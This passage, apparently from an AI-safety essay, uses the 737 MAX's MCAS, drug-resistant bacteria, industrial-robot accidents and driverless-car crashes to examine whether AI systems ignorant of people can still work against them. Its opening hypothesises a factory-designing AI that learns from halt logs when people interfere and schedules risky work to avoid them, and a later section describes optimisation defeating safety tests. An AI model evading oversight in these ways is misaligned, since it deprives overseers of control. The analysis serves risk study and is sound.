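The retraining tests in *Deep Ignorance* simulate an opponent who wants to restore the missing knowledge, but a human-blind system could learn about people without one. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their filtered models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and this didn't restore any knowledge of biological threats, because those articles contain little of it. The same articles would teach a human-blind model a great deal about people. Text about people is also free and almost unlimited, while a shortage of text might slow down someone looking for dangerous biology.

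An agent can learn about people without reading any text. Suppose the factory designer also runs the finished factory and keeps a log of halts. Workers are on the floor for 12 hours a day, and the line halts in 6% of those hours, compared with 2% of the hours at night. If halts are independent of one another, the difference reaches three standard errors, well beyond what chance would normally produce, after about 430 hours each of day and night operation, or roughly five weeks. The log will also show fewer halts at lunchtime and on Sundays, and a different pattern whenever an inspector visits. A system that tries to raise output has a reason to learn all of this, and Richens and colleagues' theorem implies that a capable planner will learn much of it.

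The system learns when people interfere before it learns what they think. That is enough for it to schedule risky work for times when people rarely interfere. Writing a report that misleads an inspector requires knowing far more about people, and a log of halts may never provide that knowledge. Ignorance is therefore likely to stop protecting people against evasion well before it stops protecting them against tailored lies. If the system can read email or search the web, the delay between the two may be very short, since it can use a fact about people as soon as it finds one.

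The owners could slow this down by wiping the system's memory after each job and never training it on data from working factories. It would then repeat its mistakes, including any that injure people, and it would still gather evidence of people during a long job. A system that only produces drawings from a simulator is much easier to keep ignorant, but its owners have to find out for themselves what its factories do to the people in them.

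## Flight controls and drug-resistant microbes that counteract people

A factory designer that stays ignorant of people could still work against them. A flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX and the evolution of drug-resistant bacteria both lack any representation of humans, yet both have repeatedly overcome people's efforts to stop them, with deadly results. Neither is an AI model, so they serve as comparisons and not as evidence of what AI models will do.

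### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make it handle like the older model, partly so that pilots wouldn't need simulator training. MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail whose angle pushes the nose up or down. Pilots call adjusting it *trimming*.

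KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of the first crash, describes the original rules:

1. MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
2. It read the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the wing, from one of the aircraft's two sensors. If the reading was above a threshold, MCAS trimmed the nose down by up to 2.5 degrees.
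3. Once the reading had fallen far enough, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.
4. If a pilot pressed the trim switch on the control wheel, MCAS stopped and reset. If the reading was still too high five seconds later, it trimmed the nose down again.

On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column cut off any nose-down trim. Boeing disabled this cutoff whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling it up.

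Nothing in these rules represented a pilot. Pressing the trim switch sent an electrical signal that ended the current activation and started a timer.

### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali replaced an aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. On the next flight, the crew struggled with MCAS through 12 activations over 3 minutes and 40 seconds before they cut the power to the stabilizer's motor. They then trimmed with a hand wheel and landed safely in Jakarta.

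The next morning, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610, with 189 people on board. A false stall warning shook the captain's control column from the moment the nose wheel lifted. When the crew retracted the flaps, the software trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain trimmed it back up, and the crew extended the flaps but retracted them again nearly three minutes later.

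In the remaining six and a half minutes, the flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. The captain kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet by reversing most of each nose-down command. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, so the crew didn't know what was pushing the nose down. The first officer was busy with a checklist for unreliable airspeed. When the captain handed over control, he didn't mention how much he had been trimming, and the first officer trimmed much less.

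The table shows the last minute. On the trim scale, 0 is fully nose-down. The captain had kept control by holding the setting above 5, and it was 5.4 when he handed over.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest recorded setting | Pull on the control column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 s | 1 s | 3.4 | |
| 39 | 3 s | 5 s | 2.9 | 29 kg |
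| 27 | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 11 | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 | 42 kg |
| 1 | until the end | none | | |

US rules limit the pull a design may require to 34 kilograms, and only briefly. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing everyone on board.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the toll from the two 737 MAX crashes to 346. Ethiopian investigators blamed repeated nose-down inputs triggered by a single faulty sensor, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that a bird had most likely knocked off the sensor's vane. It also pointed out that Boeing had told airlines about MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores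 Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's view that the crew could have recovered with the procedures they had. However, after the first crash, regulators had required only written instructions, not formal training.

MCAS had no model of humans, but Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would start to respond within three seconds and then trim away the extra force on the column. Its engineers and test pilots therefore judged repeated activations no worse than a single one. KNKT found that real crews, distracted by several alarms at once, behaved differently.

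### Controllers that cancel disturbances

A *feedback controller* measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Anything else that pushes the quantity away from the target is a *disturbance*, whether it comes from the weather or a person.

Suppose a heater has to keep a room at 20 °C when it is 10 °C outside. The room loses 100 watts for each degree of difference, so the heater runs at 1,000 watts. Someone who finds the room stuffy then opens a window, which raises the loss to 150 watts per degree. How much the room cools depends on how the heater responds.

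| Heater's rule | Final temperature | Final power |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at 1,000 watts | 16.7 °C | 1,000 W |
| Add 200 watts for each degree below 20 °C | 18.6 °C | 1,286 W |
| Keep adding power until the room is back at 20 °C | 20 °C | 1,500 W |

The third rule, which engineers call *integral control*, completely cancels the cooling effect of the open window. It would do the same if a storm had broken the glass, because the controller receives only a temperature. The person can still cool the room by opening more windows than the heater can make up for, or by unplugging the heater.

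The 737 has a function of this kind, called Speed Trim, in the same system as MCAS. When the aircraft slows down, Speed Trim lowers the nose to regain speed, and when the aircraft speeds up, it raises the nose.

MCAS partly fits the pattern. When a sensor reading exceeded a threshold, MCAS pushed the nose down. With a working sensor, this would have lowered the reading and MCAS would have stopped. On flight 610, the reading stayed about 21 degrees too high however far the nose dropped.

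The size of an MCAS command depended on the angle of attack and the airspeed, not on how hard the pilots resisted, so MCAS was not treating their trimming as a disturbance to cancel. A heater under integral control, by contrast, raises its output the longer something holds the temperature down. MCAS stopped whenever the pilots pressed the trim switch, but the same press reset it, so their resistance helped it to keep activating. KNKT lists three ways the crew could have recovered: trimming for long enough each time, using the cutout switches, or no longer pressing the trim switch, since MCAS would then not have reset.

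This failure was accidental, because MCAS didn't search for anything and so couldn't select actions that overcame the pilots' corrections. Disabling the column cutoff removed one of the pilots' defences, but engineers had chosen to do that.

### Bacteria that outlast the drugs

Drug resistance is an adversarial failure because selection favours bacteria for surviving what people use against them. Suppose an infection has a billion bacteria, ten of which happen to resist a drug. The drug kills all but one in a million of the others, leaving about 1,000 ordinary bacteria and the 10 resistant ones. If the survivors multiply back to a billion in the same proportions, about 10 million are now resistant. A second course of the drug again leaves about 1,000 ordinary bacteria, but now nearly all the survivors are resistant. As with Ofria's digital organisms, no individual has to learn anything or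 represent people.

Methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* (MRSA) shows that evolution can defeat a deliberate countermeasure. Penicillin kills bacteria by blocking enzymes that build their cell walls, but many staphylococci came to produce another enzyme that breaks penicillin down. Chemists designed methicillin to withstand that enzyme, and doctors began using it around 1960. Within a few years, hospitals were finding resistant strains. These strains carry a gene for a different wall-building enzyme that methicillin hardly binds to, so they can build their walls despite the drug.

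Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimate that 1.14 million more people died in 2021 than would have died if drugs could have treated every resistant infection. Compared with a world in which those infections never happened, the figure is 4.71 million. They forecast that the two figures will reach 1.91 million and 8.22 million in 2050. On the first measure, the forecast total from 2025 to 2050 is more than 39 million deaths, according to CIDRAP's *Study forecasts more than 39 million deaths from antimicrobial resistance by 2050*.

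The World Health Organization was still using these estimates in November 2026, according to *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050* (Shetty, 2026). The estimates rely on statistical modelling, including for countries with no data, and may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries, in which resistance accounted for a much larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than in earlier models.

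People can reduce the harm without making bacteria less resistant. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five, which they think shows how much preventing infections matters. Over the same period, such deaths rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over, and deaths from MRSA more than doubled, from 57,200 to 130,000 a year.

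Using fewer antibiotics weakens selection for resistance, but the near-term gain may be modest. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) compares antibiotic use with resistance in 114 countries. It estimates that 10% less use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths a year, roughly 3% of the 2021 toll. The data are observational, so they can't establish that lower use would cause all of that reduction.

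### A fixed rule and a search

MCAS followed the same rule each time it activated on flight 610. The cutout switches had worked the day before, and no change in the software had made them less effective. Bacteria, by contrast, evolve resistance to the drugs people use against them. A drug tends to become less effective as doctors keep using it, and the same tends to happen to its replacement.

For AI, MCAS is mainly a warning about giving a simple system a lot of power. Boeing counted 25 false or early stall warnings on 737s, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in over 240 million flight hours. On older 737s, such a fault shook the control column and disrupted some instrument readings, but on the MAX it could also move the tail. Similarly, suppose the factory designer's production line restarts itself five seconds after any halt unless a sensor detects a jam. A worker who halts the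 line to free a trapped colleague would have to keep pressing the stop button, even though the restart program contains nothing about workers.

The pilots' resistance was also useful information that MCAS did not use. When a pilot pulls on the control column with 40 kilograms of force, the software is quite likely to be wrong. A system with a model of pilots might have inferred this, which is an argument against keeping such systems human-blind. But the eventual fix didn't require a human model. According to Boeing, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never trims further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

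Such limits are reliable only if the system doesn't search for ways around them. A system that does is more like bacteria, which show that a search can defeat well-informed, determined opponents for decades without any knowledge of them. The closest counterpart in AI development is the cycle of testing and repair that Kumar and Garrabrant warn about, where the tests play the role of the drug.

That comparison is weak in several ways. Bacteria multiply in enormous numbers in hospitals, farms and sewers, where nobody controls which ones survive, whereas developers usually decide which version of a model to keep and can return to an earlier one. Bacteria also depend on chance mutations and borrowed genes, while the usual methods for training neural networks calculate which changes will raise the score, so a trained system might need far fewer attempts to find a way past a test.

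The most important difference is that neither MCAS nor bacterial evolution plans. MCAS couldn't disable the cutout switches in advance, and bacteria can't prepare for a drug that chemists haven't invented, though a defence against one drug sometimes works against the next. A planning system might prevent or prepare for such countermeasures, so these cases could understate the danger from AI. They could also overstate it, because developers can train a planner to accept interruption, and nobody can do that with bacteria. Both cases were also chosen because people failed to stop the system, so they can't show how often such failures happen. Many thermostats and autopilots stop when someone switches them off.

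People eventually responded to both problems. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months, as Flightradar24's *ethiopian 302 final report* recounts, while they and Boeing changed the aircraft. The software didn't change on its own, so engineers had to fix it only once, although a second aircraft crashed before they did. Bacteria keep evolving resistance, so people have to keep developing new treatments, and Shetty quotes a WHO official who warns that these aren't keeping pace.

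An AI system could resemble either case, depending on whether it keeps learning while people use it. If a factory's owners freeze its control software, they can study a failure and correct it before restarting the line. If they keep retraining the software on the factory's output, it also learns from each new safeguard, so one that worked last year may no longer work.

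## Accident records of industrial robots

Car makers have used robots since 1961. Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and don't learn from experience. CDC's *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker*, a post by officials of the US workplace-safety institute NIOSH, describes most of them as unaware of their surroundings. They are strong enough to kill, so their accident records show what happens when people work near a powerful machine that can't sense them.

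### Three deaths

In January 1979, Robert Williams, aged 25, was working at a Ford plant in Michigan, where a one-ton robot fetched parts from storage. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, people considered the robot too slow, and Williams was getting a part from a bin himself when its arm hit his head and killed him. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports that the robot kept working and that nobody found Williams for half an hour. His family sued the manufacturer, arguing that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise, and a jury awarded them $10 million.

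In June 2015, a young contractor was helping to set up a robot at a Volkswagen factory in Baunatal, Germany, when it started up, grabbed him and crushed him against a metal plate. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Robot kills worker at VW plant* (2015) relays reports that he was standing inside the safety cage and that a second man outside it was unhurt. Volkswagen initially blamed human error, according to Fox Business' *Robot grabs worker, causing fatal injuries at Volkswagen plant in Germany*, while NIOSH officials considered the cause unclear.

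In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in South Korea crushed a man who had come to check that it was working properly. The robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. The first reports, such as The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), suggested that it had failed to tell him apart from the boxes. A police official rejected this the next day. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the robot. The official said the machine wasn't sophisticated enough to confuse a human with a box. It had sensors for finding boxes, which apparently detected the one the man was carrying.

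None of these robots was searching for better ways to do its job, so the failures were accidental. In all three cases, the victim was inside the robot's working area to do part of the robot's job or to get it running properly.

### Deaths and injuries in the records

Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, counted 41 robot-related deaths in US workplaces from 1992 to 2017. The national census of fatal work injuries had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless" and read each match.

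| Circumstance or robot type | Deaths | Share of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot fixed in place | 34 | 83% |
| Robot hit the person while moving under its own power | 32 | 78% |
| Someone was doing maintenance on the robot | 24 | 59% |
| Die-casting or injection-moulding robot | 6 | 15% |
| Robotic forklift | 4 | 10% |
| Welding robot | 4 | 10% |
| Press robot | 3 | 7% |

Seventeen of the descriptions specify the type of maintenance. In 12 of them, someone was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault, all jobs that bring people close to a machine that has stopped but may start again. In one case, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated.

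The true figures are probably higher, because many descriptions are short and some may not mention that the machine was a robot. The total also depends on what counts as a robot. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths over a slightly shorter period, 1992 to 2015.

Non-fatal injuries are much more common. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) found 1,076 claims, one of which led to death benefits. About 85% involved no more than a week off work. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the injuries, overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, caused 21%, and slips, trips and falls caused 11%. The robot had no power at the time in at least 19% of the claims. Many robot-related injuries therefore have little to do with what a robot can sense.

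The researchers classed 76% of the claims as involving collaborative applications, in which people and robots share a workspace. This category includes welding and material handling, and the claims go back to 2001, before robots designed for shared workspaces were common. The figure therefore doesn't show that such robots caused most of the injuries.

From 2009 to 2019, South Korea recorded 369 robot accidents that injured operators, according to *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*. More than 95% of them happened in manufacturing.

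### Fences, gates and light beams

In 2025, ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program. The protections in the standard differ in how much the machine has to detect.

A *cage* protects people even if the robot can't detect them. Engineers work out how far the arm can reach and put a fence beyond that, so the arm can't reach anyone who stays outside, however it moves.

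People eventually have to enter a robot's cage. DGUV Forum, a German journal on workplace accidents, describes a fitter who entered one to repair a fault. His supervisor found the gate open, closed it and started the machine, which severely injured the fitter. The fence can also be part of the danger. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* recounts the 1984 death of a die-casting operator with 15 years' experience, whom a robot trapped against a steel safety bar. He had entered the robot's area without shutting off the power.

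An *interlock* stops the robot when someone opens the gate, and a *light curtain* stops it when anything breaks one of a row of light beams. Both devices signal only that something may have entered, so the robot stops for a worker, a dog or a falling box alike.

But a gate switch detects only whether the gate is open, so once the gate has closed, it gives the same signal whether the cage is empty or has a fitter inside. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, therefore has separate clauses on preventing people from being trapped, on unexpected restarts and on resetting the system after a stop. Layne recommends shutting off the power completely and locking it off during such work, so that nobody can restart the robot by mistake.

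Light curtains are also harder to use where goods have to pass through them. Stopping the robot for every pallet would be impractical, so engineers have the curtain switch off briefly when a pallet arrives, which is called *muting*. The system then has to distinguish pallets from people, at least crudely, and a person who enters with a pallet may not trigger a stop.

### Distance, force and recognition

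Roberta Nelson Shea, who led the group that revised the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, stresses in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that a fence isn't compulsory. Scanners or the robot's own safety functions can protect people instead.

With *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows or stops as something approaches. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while its arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes steadily for 0.4 seconds. In that half second, the person covers 0.8 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before braking and 0.2 metres while braking. The robot must therefore begin to react when the person and the arm are at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor errors and outstretched hands.

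If the arm moved at half the speed and stopped in half the time, about 0.6 metres would be enough. The robot needs to measure distance and speed, but it doesn't need to know what is approaching. The engineers choose the walking speed used in the calculation, because they know how people move.

*Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps it gentle. It can require less sensing than distance monitoring, because the robot may only have to measure the resistance its arm meets. The people who set the limits, however, need detailed knowledge of the human body. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's accident insurers, gives these limits:

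| Part of the body | Force while clamping (newtons) | Force in a brief bump (newtons) |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | no higher limit |
| Forehead | 130 | no higher limit |
| Chest | 140 | 280 |
| Hand or finger | 140 | 280 |
| Thigh or knee | 220 | 440 |

A force of 140 newtons is about the weight of 14 kilograms. An earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, included these limits, and the 2025 revision incorporated most of that specification's requirements. DIN's *Collaborative Safety* lists a new project on contact thresholds that began in June 2025.

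The guide also limits pressure. A force of 100 newtons on the back of the hand is within the force limit. Applied through a flat pad of 2 square centimetres, it produces 50 newtons per square centimetre, well below the pressure limit of about 200, but through an edge of a quarter of a square centimetre it produces 400, about twice the limit. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Nelson Shea gives the example of a weak robot that handles a knife. The revised standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" for a related reason. The tool and the task matter as much as the arm, so only a whole application can be safe for people to share.

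The pressure limits come from tests in which 100 volunteers reported when pressure began to hurt. The researchers set each limit at the third quartile, so about three quarters of the volunteers already felt some pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and aim to prevent even minor injuries. The robot receives all this knowledge as a few numbers, so its arm stops pushing at the same force whether it presses against a person's chest or a sack of flour.

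*Recognizing people* requires the most from the machine. Suresh and colleagues describe research on camera systems that mark out zones around people and obstacles, so that a robot can anticipate where workers will move and plan a path around them. This could avoid many unnecessary stops, but a camera system may miss someone in an unusual posture. A light curtain stops the robot for a crouching worker without having to recognize the shape as human. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) conclude in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* that collision-avoidance systems need to detect individual limbs, and they single out finger amputations as an injury to reduce.

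### Why a machine that can't sense people can be fairly safe

A caged robot arm has no concept of people, and its program would run the same way if someone were standing in its path. It can still be fairly safe to work near, because the people who design its cage know how far workers can reach, how fast they walk and when they will need to go inside. They use this knowledge to build a barrier that the robot can't get past.

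The German insurers' guide says that when engineers measure how hard a robot can hit someone, they may count only the limits that its certified safety functions enforce. If the ordinary program also moves the arm slowly, they must ignore that, either by switching off the extra limits or by assuming the greatest force, speed and range. The protection then doesn't depend on how the program moves the arm. In principle, the same test could apply to a robot with a machine-learned program, even if nobody understood that program.

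Nelson Shea says that Part 1 of the revised standard requires more than 20 such functions, compared with just a few in 2011. The revision also adds cybersecurity requirements, which matter because an intruder could change a software speed limit much more easily than a steel fence.

This approach protects people from harm by omission without changing the robot's objective, but it works only if the machine's effects stay inside the barrier and the machine doesn't control the barrier. A fence can stop an arm, but not solvent fumes. A robot arm can't redesign its cage, but the factory designer could leave out light curtains for the same reason that it puts emergency stops out of easy reach. If workers trip a curtain 20 times a day and each trip stops the line for two minutes, a line that runs 16 hours a day loses about 4% of its output. The owners would have to make the curtains a requirement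 that the designer couldn't drop to raise output.

Maintenance weakens the protection even around a simple robot arm, because people have to cross the barrier. Their safety then depends on whether they have locked off the power, and the robot can't detect that they forgot.

### Missing rates and new kinds of robot

None of these counts measures injuries per hour spent near robots. Suresh and colleagues found that claims in Ohio fell by 51% over 20 years, and they think better safety standards may have contributed. But they couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Their data also leave out most very large employers, and the last year they covered was 2020, when the pandemic disrupted factories.

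Layne's count of deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of five or six years. Meanwhile, the number of robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that each robot became less dangerous, but the installation figures aren't specific to the United States, and a robot behind a fence may spend years without anyone near it.

Death rates per hour would be especially useful for maintenance, which accounted for 59% of the deaths. If maintenance made up 5% of the hours that people spend near robots, an hour of it would be about 27 times as deadly as an hour of other work near them. If it made up half the hours, it would be about 1.4 times as deadly. A full comparison would also have to include the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous jobs.

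These records contain little evidence about the humanoid and mobile robots that companies were introducing in factories and warehouses in 2025 and 2026. Layne's data end in 2017 and include only seven deaths involving mobile robots. In Ohio, mobile robots accounted for 6% of claims. Part 2 of the revised ISO 10218 doesn't cover service robots, places open to the public, or the hazards that arise when a robot arm travels on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025). A separate American standard, R15.08, covers industrial mobile robots.

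Like driverless cars, robots that move around among people can't rely on a fence, so they have to depend more on distance monitoring, force limits and recognition. Even stopping may be unsafe for a two-legged robot, because it can fall on someone if it loses power. Lifting a 20-kilogram box takes about 200 newtons, more than the limit for clamping a hand, so a humanoid strong enough for warehouse work can't be made safe just by limiting its strength. It has to detect when it is pressing on something it shouldn't, and let go without losing its balance.

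## Crash records of driverless cars

A driverless car can't work behind a fence. If it stopped for everything its sensors picked up, as a robot behind a light curtain does, it would hardly move, so it has to tell people from other objects and predict where they will go.

A driverless car can fail to detect a person, detect them but predict their movement wrongly, or lack a rule that people rely on, such as the one against passing a stopped school bus. Crash investigations are detailed enough to distinguish these failures.

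### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place without a crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the car's software predicted the paths of objects. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". Most labels came with a typical goal, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The software predicted a path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary.

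The table shows how the software labelled Herzberg.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
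| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, so a record of Herzberg's positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. The software repeatedly discarded that record. When it briefly kept one label for her, it predicted that she would travel along the road, as a car or a cyclist would.

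The software never labelled her a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, though if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, it might have predicted from her movement that she would cross. NBC Boston quotes a stronger statement from another NTSB document, that the system couldn't classify an object as a pedestrian at all unless it was near a crosswalk. Either way, the designers had built in where people are supposed to cross, but not that people also cross elsewhere.

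The car had enough time to stop. Its software limited how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could increase. Within those limits, it needed about 41 metres to stop from 44 mph (71 km/h). It was still that far from Herzberg a little over two seconds before impact, and had already been detecting her for more than three seconds.

When the software finally predicted a collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and relied on the operator to take over in an emergency. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently, because Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision entirely. The delay probably mattered less than the failure to predict the collision sooner. If the car had started braking immediately within its software's limits, it would still have hit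 her at 30 mph or more, instead of 39.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object, and to brake hard even when that can only soften the impact.

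### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise (2024) published an analysis of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety researcher Koopman (2024), combines the timelines in that analysis with those in an accompanying legal report.

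| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal. The taxi is moving towards it at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane. It has sped up to about 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The taxi stops tracking her reliably. |
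| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. |
| −0.25 | The taxi starts to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres. |

The taxi had first detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her and had correctly labelled her a pedestrian. It sped up towards her because it predicted, correctly, that she would be out of its lane in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. Slowing down gives drivers time to react if a pedestrian does something unexpected, such as turning back. The taxi gave up that margin because its software had high confidence in its prediction. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, also identified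 two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

The software next failed to predict that the Nissan would hit the woman. It had forecast paths for both that were consistent with a collision, but it compared those paths only with the taxi's own route, not with each other. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi kept its speed for about a second and then sped up slightly.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about how much this matters. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely by starting to brake as she landed in its lane, but that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have reacted in time. Koopman replies that at least some drivers would have braked when they saw the Nissan hit her. Exponent also lists the taxi's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor.

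The taxi dragged the woman because it failed to detect her position accurately. At close range, the taxi's own body blocked much of its laser sensors' view, and its software classified the crash as a side collision. After such a collision, the software would pull the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, the software didn't treat that lane as a place to stop.

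A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected her legs briefly but didn't classify or track them. According to Exponent, how it classified her made no difference at this stage, because after a collision the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. The problem was that the software didn't have her position.

Her body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel spin, which caused the software to stop the car. Koopman reports that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres. Like the pilots' pull on the control column of the 737 MAX, her resistance was evidence that something was wrong, but the software could classify it only as a mechanical fault.

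Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the same defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total. With the corrected software, the taxi would have stayed where it was. Koopman suggests that a car should wait for a remote assistant after a collision. Cruise's assistants connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving by then.

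### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus stops and flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In December 2025, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because the cars could drive past these stopped buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. In one case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the road.

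Waymo said it had finished installing the fix by mid-November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the fix had worked. The regulator said most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

The cars often slowed or stopped before they passed the bus, which suggests that they had detected it. NHTSA hasn't established the cause, but the case shows why a rule can protect people better than a prediction. A car that waits only for the people it detects may drive on when a child is hidden behind the bus, but the rule requires drivers to wait whether or not they see anyone.

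A system can follow the rule without a model of children, since it only has to recognize the flashing lights and stay stopped until they turn off. But someone who understands people had to write the rule, and Waymo's engineers still have to make the car follow it reliably. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars over a similar problem in June 2026. Some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites.

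The number of school-bus violations is hard to interpret without knowing how many buses the cars encountered, or how often human drivers pass them.

### Waymo's crash rates

Individual cases show how cars fail, but not how often. Waymo publishes crash figures for its cars without a human driver, which had covered 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by the end of June 2026. The table compares the number of crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes in which anyone was reported injured, whoever was at fault.

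| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

Chance alone can't explain the difference, even with a count as small as seven. If the expected figure is right, that count is compatible with a true reduction of about 84% to 97%.

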